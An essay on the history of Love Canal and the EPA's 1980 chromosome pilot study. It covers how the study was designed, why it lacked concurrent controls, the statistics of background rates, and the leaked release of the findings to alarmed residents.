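# The 1980 Chromosome Study at Love Canal and the Release of Preliminary Findings in a Crisis

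## Love Canal before 1980 and what a chromosome test can show

Love Canal is a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, that grew up around an old chemical dump. On 17 May 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that 11 of 36 residents in a small study had damaged chromosomes. The study had no unexposed comparison group, and no outside scientist had reviewed it. Two days later angry residents held two EPA officials for about six hours, and on 21 May President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency that opened the way for another 710 families to leave, according to the Niagara Gazette's *Love Canal Chronology* (1980). Scientists who reviewed the study afterwards doubted that its results meant anything. People have argued since about whether the EPA should have withheld the results until it had better evidence or shared them immediately with the residents who had given blood.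 The same choice arises with other early, uncertain signs of danger, including preliminary tests of what AI systems can help people do.

By May 1980 the residents had already lived through two years of official warnings and official reassurances.

### The dump and the school

In 1894, the entrepreneur William T. Love began digging a canal to supply water power to a model city he planned. He ran out of money and left a trench about 3,000 feet long and 100 feet wide, which the Hooker company, a local chemical manufacturer, later filled with waste. *Love Canal*, a history by the Levin Center, an institute that studies congressional oversight, reports that Hooker dumped 21,800 tons between 1942 and 1953. The Gazette gives the dates as 1947 to 1952. The later starting date is probably based on when Hooker took ownership. In its own *Love Canal*, a pamphlet written in its defence, the company stated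 that it began dumping under a licence in 1942 and became the owner on 29 April 1947.

In 1953 Hooker sold the site to the Niagara Falls Board of Education for one dollar. The deed stated that the land was filled with chemical waste, passed the risk to the board and barred later claims against the company. Hooker maintained that it sold only because the board had raised the possibility of taking the land by condemnation, and that its representatives went before the board twice in November 1957 to oppose selling parts of it for housing. The minutes of the second meeting mention an understanding that the land would be used only for a school and a park, but the deed did not include this restriction.

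The board built its school there and approved the removal of thousands of cubic yards of soil from the site. In 1957 and again in 1960, the city cut storm sewers through the clay, which let rainwater in. Over the years the trench filled and overflowed. By 1978 about 800 single-family houses and 240 low-income apartments stood around it, according to *Love Canal*, published by the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, which the residents' leader, Lois Gibbs, later founded. *Love Canal* also maintains that buyers were not warned about the chemical waste next door. In October 1976, after several wet years, the Gazette reported that chemicals were seeping into basements.

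### The emergency of August 1978

The state health department began sampling air and soil and interviewing families in the spring of 1978. In June the legislature gave the health commissioner a new power, still in force as section 1388 of the state's public health law. The New York State Senate's *Powers of the commissioner; emergencies* allows him to declare an emergency and take the measures he thinks necessary when toxic substances in landfills pose a "great and imminent peril" to public health. The commissioner, Robert Whalen, used this power on 2 August, when he closed the 99th Street School and told pregnant women and families with children under two in the nearest homes to leave. On 7 August Carter approved federal emergency aid, and the state began buying the two rows of houses closest to the canal. The Levin Center counts 239 families who moved, and the Gazette counts 236.

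In September the health department published its account, "Love Canal: Public Health Time Bomb". It described an environmental nightmare with "profound and devastating effects" and repeated the claim of great and imminent peril. Governor Hugh Carey later appointed five physicians under Lewis Thomas to review the Love Canal studies. Two years after the report, the Thomas panel (1980) examined why officials had used such language. The commissioner had to find such a peril before he could use his emergency power, and the state also needed a strong case for federal disaster money. The panel accepted that this was a reason, "but not a good enough reason". It found nothing in the incomplete evidence to justify the language.

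The phrase met a condition of the statute, but a parent three streets from the canal had no way of knowing that and would naturally take it as a medical opinion. The state made the effect worse by applying the warning to some families and withholding it from their neighbours. Officials told the about 700 families outside the two rows that they were not in imminent danger, as Retro Report's *Toxic Waste in the Neighborhood* recounts. Most of these families could not afford to move without help, and their houses had lost nearly all their value.

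The state had measurements to support the line it drew. *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (Vianna, Polan and colleagues, 1980), a provisional health department report, used chlorotoluene as a marker because household products are unlikely to contain it. It reported clear evidence of chlorotoluene in the basement air of 33 of the 99 houses backing onto the canal, and only traces in 4 of 256 houses further out. The difference is large, but it concerns only one route and provides little information about chemicals that might have travelled through the soil years earlier.

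The families left behind organised in August 1978 as the Love Canal Homeowners Association, which came to represent more than nine in ten residents. Its leader was Gibbs, whose son had developed asthma and seizures after the family moved to the area. The association's central demand was relocation for everyone. In December police arrested seven homeowners at a protest after the state refused to move another 54 families.

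The official position shifted several times during 1979. In February the state offered temporary relocation to pregnant women and children under two in a wider area. In August the school board closed a second school. By early September more than 200 residents were living in hotels, and then in a Catholic education centre, because of fumes from the work to contain the waste. In October a House subcommittee recommended relocating 140 more families. In November the state declared the work complete and told 110 families that they could go home. That same month, a federal report put residents' odds of cancer as high as 1 in 10. At the end of the year, the federal government sued Hooker.

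### Beverly Paigen's survey

The figure of 140 families came from Beverly Paigen, a biologist at the Roswell Park Memorial Institute in Buffalo who advised the homeowners. Roswell Park belonged to the state health department, so she was disputing the findings of her own employer. *Health Hazards at Love Canal* (Paigen, 1979), her testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the work began. Residents had marked illnesses on a map and seen clusters, and older neighbours recognised that these followed streams that had once crossed the canal. Builders had filled the stream beds with loose rubble, through which water still moved easily.

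On Paigen's advice, the residents set their first notes aside and telephoned every home to ask the same questions. More than 75 per cent of the homes took part. Paigen then used old aerial photographs, geological maps and family snapshots to divide the houses into "wet" ones, on former streams or swamps, and "dry" ones, and compared the two groups.

| Outcome | Wet areas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
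| Miscarriages | 39 of 155 pregnancies (25.2%) | 61 of 714 before the women moved to Love Canal (8.5%) |
| Birth defects, residents' reports | 24 of 120 children (20.0%) | 12 of 176 in dry areas (6.8%) |
| Birth defects, state's verified cases | 15 of 120 children (12.5%) | 9 of 176 in dry areas (5.1%) |
| Urinary disease | 22 of 314 people (7.0%) | 21 of 826 in dry areas (2.5%) |

She also surveyed 101 of the families who had already left, and 67 of them reported a major improvement in health. She asked Congress to move the 140 families in wet homes immediately and warned that as many as 500 more might have to follow.

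Paigen listed the faults of the survey herself. Lay people were reporting diseases to lay people, both had an interest in the outcome, and she had no money to check the reports against medical records. Those faults could have exaggerated the effect, but she argued that two others would make it look smaller than it was. She compared heavily exposed homes with moderately exposed ones, with no unexposed group, and she mostly left out the evacuated families, who had lived closest to the waste.

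The Thomas panel harshly criticized the study, calling it "literally impossible to interpret". It objected that Paigen had relied on anecdotal answers from a narrowly selected group, had no adequate controls, had not confirmed the illnesses medically and had ignored age differences between the wet and dry areas. The objection about selection is hard to reconcile with a survey that reached three homes in four. The objection about age is serious, because miscarriage becomes more common as women get older and every woman in the survey was older after moving to Love Canal than before. Some of the rise from 8.5 to 25.2 per cent would therefore have happened anywhere. The method was also circular, because the idea about stream beds came from the residents' map and the same residents then supplied the data to test it.

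The birth defects in the third row of the table are harder to dismiss, because the state had checked them against physicians' records. They were still about two and a half times as common in the wet areas. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about two times in a hundred, by the chi-square test Paigen used for her other comparisons. This does not show that chemicals were the cause, but biased reporting cannot explain the whole pattern.

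The state's scientists tested the idea. They interviewed residents door to door for seven months, tried to confirm each miscarriage through records or doctors, and allowed for the mother's age and number of earlier pregnancies. They compared the results with a large Canadian study, a neighbourhood just north of the canal and the dry homes, but conceded that chemicals might have reached the last two as well. The Thomas panel judged the data on miscarriage and low birth weight to be suggestive at most. In 1979 David Axelrod, Whalen's successor as commissioner, had described a "small but significant increase" in the risk of miscarriages and birth defects. He and Paigen therefore agreed that something might be wrong outside the first two rows, but disagreed about how much and about whether whole families should be moved permanently. When the panel attacked her work in 1980, Paigen replied, according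 to Time's *Another look at Love Canal*, that it had been a voluntary effort and only preliminary.

All of these studies counted illnesses, which are rare in a small neighbourhood and have many causes. Chromosome damage seemed to be a more direct sign that chemicals had got into people's bodies. In 1978 the state had asked the EPA to pay for health studies that included chromosome tests, but the agency had refused.

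### How the test works

Chromosomes are the packages of DNA in a cell's nucleus, 46 in a normal human cell. They are visible as separate bodies only while the cell is dividing, and the white blood cells used in the test, called lymphocytes, rarely divide in the bloodstream. To make them divide, a technician mixes a blood sample with a nutrient solution and a plant extract that triggers division, then keeps the mixture at body temperature for two or three days. She then adds colchicine or a similar drug, which stops the cells in mid-division, when the chromosomes are most compact. A weak salt solution swells the cells so that the chromosomes drift apart. She fixes the cells with alcohol and acid, drops them onto a glass slide, where they flatten, and stains them. A scorer searches the slide under a microscope for cells with well-spread chromosomes, examines perhaps 50 to 200 of these cells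 per person, and records every defect.

At this stage each chromosome consists of two identical copies, the chromatids, joined at a narrow point called the centromere. During division the cell pulls on the centromere to move one copy to each side. A chromatid break runs through one copy, and a chromosome break runs through both at the same place. If a chromosome breaks near both ends, the broken ends can join to form a ring. The pieces that come off have no centromere and are called acentric fragments. The cell can't pull them to either side, so they often disappear in later divisions, and a culture grown for an extra day can show fewer of them. Visible changes in structure like these are called chromosomal aberrations.

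In a sister chromatid exchange, the two copies of a chromosome swap matching stretches. The copies are identical, so the chromosome looks unchanged. To see the swap, a technician grows the cells for two rounds of division in a chemical that replaces one of the building blocks of DNA. One chromatid then stains darker than the other, and an exchange shows up as a switch from dark to light along its length. Healthy people have several exchanges in every cell. Many chemicals that damage DNA raise the number, but an exchange removes nothing from the chromosome, and what it means for health is even less certain than for a break.

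Everyone has some chromosome aberrations. Cells make mistakes when they copy DNA, and the number of damaged cells tends to rise with age. Smoking and medical X-rays add to the damage, and the effects of X-rays can persist for years in long-lived lymphocytes. Viral infections can temporarily cause chromosome breaks. The Thomas panel gave measles as an example and noted that this damage has no known later consequences. Culturing can also cause breaks if the blood deteriorated in transit or the cells grew poorly.

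The count also depends on the scorer. A pale gap in a chromatid may be a break or a stretch that took up little stain. A dark speck beside a chromosome may be an acentric fragment or a bit of debris, and two overlapping chromosomes can look like a single abnormal one. The scorer also decides which cells are spread well enough to count. Trained people looking at the same slide can reach different totals in good faith, so the panel insisted that highly specialised professionals judge the results.

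### What an excess means for a group and for one person

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that healthy people average one break in every 100 cells, that exposure doubles this to two, and that a laboratory scores 100 cells from each person and labels anyone with three or more breaks abnormal. By chance alone, about 8 of every 100 unexposed people would get the label. About 32 of every 100 exposed people would get it, and the other 68 would look normal despite the same exposure. The result is a poor guide to any one person's exposure, but the group totals are far more informative, with about 100 breaks among 100 unexposed people, give or take 10, and about 200 among 100 exposed people. Real people also differ for reasons besides chance, which makes an individual result even less reliable.

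Whether chromosome damage from an exposure leads to disease is a separate question, and the best evidence available in 1980 came from survivors of the atomic bombs. Scientists of the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American and Japanese body that followed the survivors' health, examined lymphocytes from people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki more than twenty years after the bombings. The share of cells with chromosome aberrations rose with each person's estimated radiation dose. Rates of leukaemia and several other cancers also rose with the dose, so groups with more chromosome damage had more cancer.

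Most atomic bomb survivors with damaged lymphocytes did not get cancer, and some with few chromosome aberrations did. Survivors with similar estimated doses had quite different aberration counts. Radiation caused both the aberrations and the cancers, but a doctor could not use a patient's aberrations to predict whether that patient would get cancer. The damage also did not pass to children, because lymphocytes play no part in reproduction. Studies of children whom survivors conceived after the bombings found no clear excess of birth defects.

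Such an inference was much harder to support at Love Canal. The researchers in Japan had thousands of subjects, a single kind of exposure, a dose estimate for each person, and a comparison group of survivors who had been too far away to receive much radiation. A few hundred families in Niagara Falls lived near more than 200 chemicals, and nobody knew which ones each person had taken in, or how much. The Thomas panel thought that the chromosome test might be useful for surveying populations but was of "questionable significance" for individuals or small groups. Still, the panel wrote that confirmed damage at Love Canal would show that something in the environment was affecting residents' bodies, and would greatly weaken the view that their only injuries were psychological.

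### Controls and blinding

Nobody's count is zero, so a laboratory can identify an excess only by comparing people with others. A concurrent control is a group of similar but unexposed people whose samples the laboratory takes, cultures and scores together with those of the exposed group. The two groups should match above all in age, smoking habits, and history of X-rays and recent illness. A historical control is a group whose samples a laboratory processed in earlier work, often for another purpose.

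Historical controls are cheap and sometimes the only ones available, but they can make a change in the laboratory look like an effect of exposure. Suppose, in the invented example, that nothing has happened to the 100 supposedly exposed people, but a new batch of nutrient solution or a stricter scorer has raised the count to two breaks per 100 cells for anybody's blood. Compared with an older group that had one break per 100 cells, they would show the same doubling that exposure would have caused. Testing more people would not help, because the error is the same in every sample and a larger study would only make it look more certain. If control blood had gone through the same process in the same week, its count would also have doubled and there would have been no difference. The Thomas panel called the test "without value" unless the laboratory has a matched control group.

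Blind scoring guards against bias in the person reading the slides, since a scorer who expects damage may see it in doubtful specks without intending to cheat. Someone else replaces the names on the slides with codes and mixes slides from exposed people with those from controls, so that the scorer does not know which is which until the counts are final. The state's pregnancy study had taken a similar precaution when it sorted houses into wet and dry. The Cornell University engineers who traced the old stream beds on aerial photographs did not know what hypotheses their map would be used to test. Blind scoring of chromosomes requires concurrent controls, because if every slide comes from an exposed person, coding the slides does not conceal who was exposed.

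## How the pilot study was made and what it reported

The chromosome study that the EPA announced in May 1980 began as a search for evidence in a lawsuit. The federal government was suing Hooker for $124.5 million over waste at Love Canal and three other sites in the Niagara Falls area, and the Justice Department asked the EPA to test residents' chromosomes for the case. Most of the detail about what followed comes from Gina Bari Kolata's *Love Canal: False Alarm Caused by Botched Study* (1980), a news article in *Science* that was hostile to the study but quoted the people responsible for it. Stephen Gage, the EPA's assistant administrator for research, told Kolata that the study was "a small fishing expedition".

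Kolata wrote that the EPA meant the report as legal evidence, not as science. That purpose does little to excuse the study's design, because to use chromosome damage against Hooker, the government would still have had to show that people at Love Canal had more of it than people elsewhere. Hooker's lawyers could have hired cytogeneticists, who study chromosomes, to point out that the government had not shown this. The lawsuit may explain the secrecy better than it explains the design, since an agency preparing for trial has a reason to keep its evidence from outsiders.

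One of those outsiders was the New York State health department. The EPA had turned down the state's request for chromosome studies in 1978, and when it paid for one itself nearly two years later it did not consult the department, as the Thomas panel complained. The department's staff had measured chemicals in the air of hundreds of basements and had already found a comparison neighbourhood north of the canal for their pregnancy study. With their help, the EPA could have sorted its subjects by likely exposure and looked for unexposed people to compare them with. The EPA also did not ask outside cytogeneticists to review the plan.

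### Picciano, Paigen and the 36 residents

In January 1980 the Biogenics Corporation of Houston began the study under a contract with the EPA. The study cost about $10,000, or roughly $280 per person tested. The total was less than 0.01 per cent of the sum the government wanted from Hooker.

Dante Picciano, the company's scientific director, did the study. He was a geneticist who had worked for several years at Dow Chemical in Freeport, Texas, where he ran a programme that checked the chromosomes of more than 1,000 workers a year. Gage defended the choice by saying that Picciano had consulted for the EPA before and was very experienced at assessing chromosome damage. Both points were fair, but Picciano had left Dow after a public quarrel over a similar study, and scientists who later reviewed his Love Canal work asked why the EPA had not picked somebody less controversial.

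Beverly Paigen, whose survey of wet and dry houses had led her to call for a wider evacuation, selected the residents and helped design the study. The Thomas panel described the 36 as people living in the most severely affected area. Choosing them made sense for a first search, because any chromosome damage from the chemicals should have been easiest to find where exposure was greatest. It also meant that nobody could apply the share of abnormal results among the 36 to the roughly 700 families who still lived around the canal.

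Whether Paigen looked for exposed people or ill ones also matters, because people who have been ill tend to have had more X-rays, infections and drugs than their neighbours, and these can also break chromosomes. The cytogeneticists who reviewed the study for the Department of Health and Human Services (the HHS panel) wanted to see how she had selected people. Phyllis Whitenight, a resident whom Picciano classed as abnormal, had had breast cancer nearly five years earlier. Radiotherapy and many cancer drugs cause chromosome aberrations, but she told Kolata that she had received neither after her mastectomy.

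Time's *The Neighborhood of Fear* reported that Whitenight's husband also had an abnormal result. A married couple breathe the same air at home, but they also catch the same viruses, so two abnormal results from one household are weaker evidence than two from households at opposite ends of the neighbourhood.

Picciano examined 9,102 cells from the 36 people, according to Margery Shaw, a medical geneticist at the University of Texas in Houston who later went through his photographs. That is about 250 cells per person, more than many laboratories scored, and scoring more cells gives a better chance of catching a rare defect.

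### The missing controls

Picciano and Paigen agreed that the study should have had concurrent controls and blamed the EPA for their absence, but they explained it differently. Picciano said that the agency wanted the results so quickly that there was no time to select a control group. Paigen said that she had chosen suitable people before the study began, and that the EPA ruled them out because it did not want to spend much money.

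The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Paigen already had control subjects ready, finding them could not have caused the delay that Picciano feared. Processing their blood would still have taken some time, since 36 controls would have doubled the number of cells to score. The study ran from January to May, and the cultures need only two or three days, so most of those months went to other work. If the EPA was short of both time and money, it could have given different reasons to different people. Chuck Morgan, an EPA official, told Kolata that the agency could not comment because "this is an enforcement investigation".

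Whichever account is right, leaving out controls saved a tiny amount compared with what the EPA hoped to gain. At the study's price per person, 36 controls would have cost roughly another $10,000, and they would also have made blind scoring possible.

He used historical controls instead of new ones, comparing the residents with a group he had studied earlier that had no known exposure to toxic chemicals. He had used the same comparison group at Dow.

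### The dispute over benzene at Dow

Benzene is a solvent, also present in petrol, that damages bone marrow and can cause leukaemia. At Dow, Picciano and a colleague, Jack Kilian, compared workers exposed to benzene with the historical controls and concluded that the workers had more chromosomal aberrations than the controls. In an internal memorandum of 7 October 1977, Picciano recommended that the company tell the workers.

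At about the same time, scientists at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that studies workplace hazards, were asking Dow for the results. Dow's medical director replied in November that the study was still in progress because the company had not finished determining the workers' exposure to benzene. In January 1978, Picciano wrote to the institute that he needed a superior's clearance to send anything. Dow sent the institute the results of two chromosome studies that March. According to Kolata, Picciano and Kilian resigned because the company refused to release their work.

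Picciano then worked for a time at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets exposure limits for American workplaces. He gave the agency the benzene study, which it submitted as evidence at a hearing on a stricter limit. In 1979 he published the study in the journal *Environmental Research*.

Dow maintained that the study was wrong. Perry Gehring, its director of health and environmental sciences, told Kolata that the company had re-examined the slides and sent them to an outside consultant, and that a number of the reported aberrations could not be confirmed. Dow also said that it had repeated the study with concurrent controls and found no evidence of damage. Gehring accused Picciano and Kilian of removing cells with unusually many aberrations from their control group. If Picciano had used that group again for Love Canal, he said, "I assure you there are no controls".

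When Kolata asked him about the accusation, Picciano laughed and said that he did not remember doing that. He said that he and Dow had disagreed only about how much benzene the workers had been exposed to. In its letter of November 1977, the company mentioned unfinished exposure estimates but no trouble with the chromosome counts, which gives his account some support.

Gehring's accusation matters for Love Canal because removing the worst cells from a control group lowers its average, which makes any group later compared with it look more damaged than it is. The accusation is open to doubt because Dow faced a stricter limit and perhaps claims from its own workers, and because Kolata printed no figures from Dow's repeat study. Still, Picciano's reply fell short of a denial, and the EPA could have asked to see the original control counts before it hired him to use them again.

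The Manufacturing Chemists Association, an industry body, had two Harvard specialists examine the benzene study, and neither thought it adequate. They objected to the lack of concurrent controls and to old-fashioned staining methods. The industry had chosen these critics, but anyone could see from the study's design that their main objection, the lack of concurrent controls, was correct. Two years later the HHS panel made the same two objections to the Biogenics study.

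The legal fight over benzene was mostly about leukaemia. According to *Benzene*, a history written from a regulator's point of view, OSHA tried in 1977 to cut the limit in air from 10 parts per million to 1. It relied on a study of workers making a rubberised food wrap, who had five to ten times the usual risk of leukaemia. The oil industry argued that there was no added risk below the old limit. In July 1980 the Supreme Court held that OSHA must first show a significant risk, and the agency did not issue the new limit until 1987.

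Later research has supported Picciano's conclusion about benzene more than his method. Forni (1996), in *Benzene-induced chromosome aberrations*, re-examined four survivors of severe benzene poisoning, along with seven controls, and still found extra aberrations in the survivors up to 30 years after they fell ill. *The prevalence and persistence of aberrant promoter DNA methylation*, a study of Chinese workers, measured micronuclei, small bodies of DNA that broken or stray chromosomes leave outside a cell's nucleus. Workers with very low benzene exposure had more micronuclei than unexposed controls. In 35 workers tested in both 2009 and 2013, micronuclei increased even though the benzene in the air had fallen and their blood counts had improved.

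This evidence makes Picciano's suspicion about the Dow workers of the 1970s reasonable, but it doesn't show that they had an excess of chromosome damage. That depends on how much benzene they breathed and how accurately he counted. The evidence also weakens one possible objection to testing people at Love Canal in 1980, that any damage from years before would have disappeared. But Forni's four subjects had been poisoned badly enough to need treatment, and the Thomas panel found no sign of acute poisoning among the residents.

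### Eight people with an extra fragment

Picciano classed 11 of the 36 residents as abnormal because of chromosome breaks, chromatid breaks and what he called supernumerary acentric fragments. The EPA announced this total, but it meant little on its own. The residents did not differ significantly from the historical controls in the ordinary kinds of aberration. The case for an excess depended on the supernumerary acentric fragments, which Picciano saw in eight residents and none of the controls.

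A scorer can often match an ordinary acentric fragment to the shortened chromosome it came from. "Supernumerary" means extra, so Picciano was describing a piece with no centromere in addition to the cell's normal chromosomes. The term was his own, and the cytogeneticists on the HHS panel were not sure what he had been looking at.

By 1980 laboratories could use banding, a group of staining methods that mark the centromeres or give each chromosome its own pattern of stripes. With banding, a scorer can check whether a fragment really lacks a centromere and often which chromosome it came from. Picciano had not used it, and Shaw wrote that without it the origin of the fragments was unsettled. Some of the fragments she saw in his photographs were longer than any arm of a normal human chromosome, so a single break could not have produced them. She thought they might be chromosomes whose centromeres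 had stopped working or had separated too early. If not, pieces must have broken off and joined together. The EPA was looking for broken chromosomes, and a faulty centromere would need a different explanation.

The rate in healthy people was even less certain. Picciano told Kolata that he would expect a long acentric fragment in only 1 person in 100, an estimate he based on "my own experience". His group at Dow had screened thousands of people. Shaw also thought these fragments were very rare in normal people, but she could find no survey that had counted them separately. The estimate therefore rested on Picciano's memory of slides he had read for other purposes.

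### How much depends on the background rate

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much the result depends on that estimate. Suppose that living at Love Canal had no effect, so that each of the 36 residents had the same chance, p, of showing a fragment as anybody else. Suppose also that one person's result has no bearing on another's. The chance that exactly k of the 36 have a fragment is then

C(36, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(36 − k)

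where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 36. Adding up this expression for every k from 8 to 36 gives the chance of a result at least as striking as Picciano's.

| True rate in unexposed people | Expected number among 36 | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | about 2 in a billion |
| 5% | 1.8 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 3.6 | about 2% |
| 20% | 7.2 | about 43% |

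If the background rate was 1 per cent, as Picciano estimated, the odds of finding eight cases by chance among 36 people would be 2 in a billion. At a rate of 20 per cent, about eight cases would be expected among 36 healthy people. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the background rate. The calculation also ignores possible links between the results of couples such as the Whitenights, which would make large clusters of positive results more common than the table suggests.

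A true rate of 10 or 20 per cent should be compared with the rate Picciano would have found in unexposed people in early 1980, with the same culture conditions, number of cells and idea of what counted as a fragment. That rate could have been higher than the remembered rate of 1 per cent, which seems so far from 10 or 20. A scorer who has just noticed a new kind of object is likely to look harder for it in the next slide, and may start to include doubtful cases he would once have passed over.

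The number of cells scored also matters. If a fragment turned up in 1 of every 5,000 cells from healthy people, a laboratory that scored 50 cells per person would find one in about 1 per cent of people. If it scored 250 cells per person, as Picciano did at Love Canal, it would find one in about 5 per cent. So if his experience came from shorter counts, his estimate was too low for this study, regardless of exposure. The higher cell count alone would not explain eight cases, as the second row of the table shows, but it might if combined with a looser definition.

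The historical controls cannot substitute for controls tested in 1980, even though none of them had a fragment. In a group of 50 people, a true rate of 5 per cent would still produce no cases about 8 times in 100. A larger group would give a firmer answer, but only for the conditions under which Picciano had processed and scored it. If he had not been looking for these fragments then, or if Gehring was right about the missing cells, a count of zero is weak evidence of what he would have found in 1980.

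Thirty-six concurrent controls would have removed the need to guess. Suppose that Picciano had scored them blind together with the 36 residents, and had found fragments in eight residents and no controls. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, calculates how often all eight people with fragments would be residents by chance if exposure made no difference. The chance that the first is a resident is 36/72, the chance that the second is also a resident is 35/71, and so on down to 29/65 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about 0.0025. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.005.

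| Residents with a fragment | Controls with a fragment | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | about 0.005 |
| 8 of 36 | 1 of 36 | about 0.03 |
| 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 | about 0.08 |
| 8 of 36 | 4 of 36 | about 0.34 |

Scientists often take a difference seriously when its p-value is below 0.05. A result of eight against none, with a p-value of 0.005, would have been strong evidence that the groups differed, without relying on Picciano's memory. That value is far less extreme than 2 in a billion, but it requires much weaker assumptions. The result would not have proved that Hooker's chemicals were responsible, because the groups might still have differed in smoking or medical history, but it would have been a good reason to pay for a larger study.

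If two controls had been affected, the result would have been doubtful, and if four had been, there would have been little to announce. Even with four, the residents would have had twice as many cases as the controls, so the study would not have shown that the residents were unharmed. The EPA would have needed roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A pilot study can help estimate how many people a larger study needs, but this one couldn't because it had no control rate to use in the calculation.

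### The claim and its one qualification

In his report, dated 14 May 1980, Picciano wrote that chemical exposures at Love Canal "may be responsible for much of the apparent increase" in aberrations. In the same sentence he wrote that residents "are at an increased risk" of cancer, miscarriage and having children with birth defects. He followed this with one qualifying sentence, writing that because there was no contemporary control population, "prudence must be exerted in the interpretation of such results".

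Picciano worded the claim about chromosomes more cautiously than the claim about disease, although the evidence for disease was much weaker. He had counted aberrations but not cancers or miscarriages. To link his results to disease, he had to assume that the aberrations were in excess, that chemicals had caused them, and that the same chemicals raised the risk of disease. Each assumption added doubt, yet he wrote "may be" in the first half of his sentence, about chromosomes, and "are" in the second, about disease. He also wrote about Love Canal residents in general, although he had tested only 36 people, whom Paigen had picked.

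Picciano's qualification was accurate but too vague to help a reader without training in genetics. He did not say that there might be no excess at all, and a reader could take "prudence" to mean only that the excess might be somewhat smaller than it looked. The Thomas panel called the sentence "mildly qualifying". A resident whose own result was abnormal also needed to know that the test could not predict her health, and a warning about missing controls would not have told her that. The CDC, the federal disease-control agency, later wrote that the value of such tests for predicting an individual's health was "quite uncertain", even where they gave a good measure of exposure.

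After critics attacked the study, Picciano, Paigen and the EPA all said that people had exaggerated its significance. They told Kolata that it was only a pilot study, meant to show whether a larger and more scientific one was worth doing, and that the results had convinced them it was. Picciano had put "pilot" in the title, and he kept it there when he published the eight-page paper that year in the *Mammalian Chromosome Newsletter*. But a pilot study normally ends with a recommendation about what to do next, and Picciano concluded by telling people that they were at greater risk of cancer. It is also hard to think of a result that would have led anyone to call off the larger study. If he had found no fragments in 36 people, the residents could reasonably have replied that he had tested too few.

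Federal officials had hoped to double-check the findings before releasing them, according to Time. The EPA announced them on 17 May, three days after the date on Picciano's report.

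## The leak, the protests and the relocation, May 1980

On 14 May, the date on Picciano's report, the EPA held a public meeting in Niagara Falls to explain its plan to clean toxic waste, including dioxin, out of the storm drains in the northern part of the neighbourhood. Residents asked the agency to move them out until the job was done, because they had fallen ill during the earlier work on the canal. One told the EPA to stay off the property, because workers in gas masks had already tested a manhole in front of the resident's asthmatic daughter. On the same day the state, which had $4.5 million to buy homes around the canal, announced that its appraisals of them came to $17.9 million.

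These details come from *Love Canal Chronology* (2015), a day-by-day record that the Homeowners Association compiled during the crisis and the Center for Health, Environment & Justice later published. The association was a party to the dispute and its record is partisan, but it gives dates for events that other accounts cover in a sentence.

Relocation was already under discussion. In October 1979 the state had announced a plan to move another 550 families, and by April 1980 some 584 families wanted to sell. The plan had stalled because the city, the county and the neighbouring town of Wheatfield could not agree on a joint authority to buy the houses. On 29 March the association noted that the White House was working on a plan for temporary lodging in nearby military housing and expected to announce it in mid-May. On 29 April the White House put off the decision for another month. An official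 named Kirschenbaum said local politicians feared that temporary lodging would encourage people to leave and upset the long-term plan for the neighbourhood. A decision was therefore due around the end of May regardless of Picciano's findings.

### The leak

The EPA had only two days to check Picciano's report. At 11 p.m. on Friday 16 May, the local news announced that 11 of the 36 people tested had damaged chromosomes. The 36 had not yet received their results from the EPA, and at that hour they had nobody to call. According to the association's chronology, most of them paced all night.

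None of these accounts firmly identifies the leaker. The association wrote that the report leaked "out of EPA" but gave no name or evidence. This may have been a guess, since Biogenics also had the results and the Justice Department had requested the study. Time reported that the findings had reached some residents as well as the press, which is hard to reconcile with the association's account of residents learning the news from television. Both could be true if a few people at the centre of the campaign heard first.

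The White House's role is only slightly clearer. On 19 May a local newspaper reported that the EPA had wanted to announce an immediate evacuation together with the results, but the White House had ruled against it. This fits the delay of 29 April and would explain why the EPA published an alarming result without offering a remedy. But it is a single report, the chronology's summary of it names no source, and EPA officials had an interest in blaming somebody else. Neither the chronology nor Time mentions any Justice Department role in the release.

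### Half an hour for each family

On Saturday morning, 17 May, a team of doctors flew in for the EPA and borrowed the Homeowners Association's office, an abandoned house in the neighbourhood. From 8 a.m. until noon they called in the people who had given blood. Each family had half an hour to hear the result and ask questions. Staff then told them to leave, whether or not they had understood, so that the next family could come in. Several doctors must have been working at once, since one doctor could have seen only eight families in four hours.

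According to the association, the doctors told people with chromosome damage that they had a higher chance of cancer, reproductive disorders and children with birth defects. If the canal had caused the damage, their children might have it too, because they had lived with the same exposure. Parents asked whether a special diet or vitamins would help. The doctors answered that if the canal was the cause, the only way to protect the children was to move them out of the area.

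The doctors were careful about the cause but, like Picciano in his report, much less careful about the risk, even though the test could not predict any one person's health.

Phyllis Whitenight told Time that her result was "just the last straw". She had already had cancer, and her husband Leonard, a printer, was also among the 11. Their son Kevin, aged 10, had unexplained stomach trouble, and their daughter Debbie, 26, had miscarried three years before. Whitenight said the family had lived in fear for a long time, and "now we'll wonder what we've passed on to the children".

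The test gave no reason for that last fear, because parents do not pass damage in their blood cells to their children. The doctors were warning about children who had breathed the same air, but a frightened parent could easily think they meant inherited damage.

A doctor told Barbara Quimby, 29, that her abnormal chromosomes raised her risk of cancer and the risk of birth defects in any future children. Her older daughter had an intellectual disability and her younger one had severe breathing problems. Time's reporter found her fighting back tears. Two days later, she was one of two women who told the press that they were holding EPA officials in the same building.

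### The announcement

At noon the EPA held a press conference in Niagara Falls and an identical one in Washington. An official said that the extra fragments were "a very rare observation in any population" and attributed them to "some environmental agent". He said that cancer was the main concern, and that fewer than 1 per cent of normal people had such abnormalities, compared with more than 22 per cent of the residents tested.

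The 22 per cent was eight people out of 36. The 1 per cent was Picciano's estimate from memory, but it was presented at the press conference as a fact about normal populations. In *Love Canal: Neighborhood of Fear* (1980), a special by the Buffalo station WIVB-TV, a federal official also called two of the findings "ominous": the extra fragments and a higher number of ring chromosomes than expected in residents. The second claim was weak even by the study's standards, because the residents had not differed significantly from Picciano's earlier controls in the ordinary kinds of aberration.

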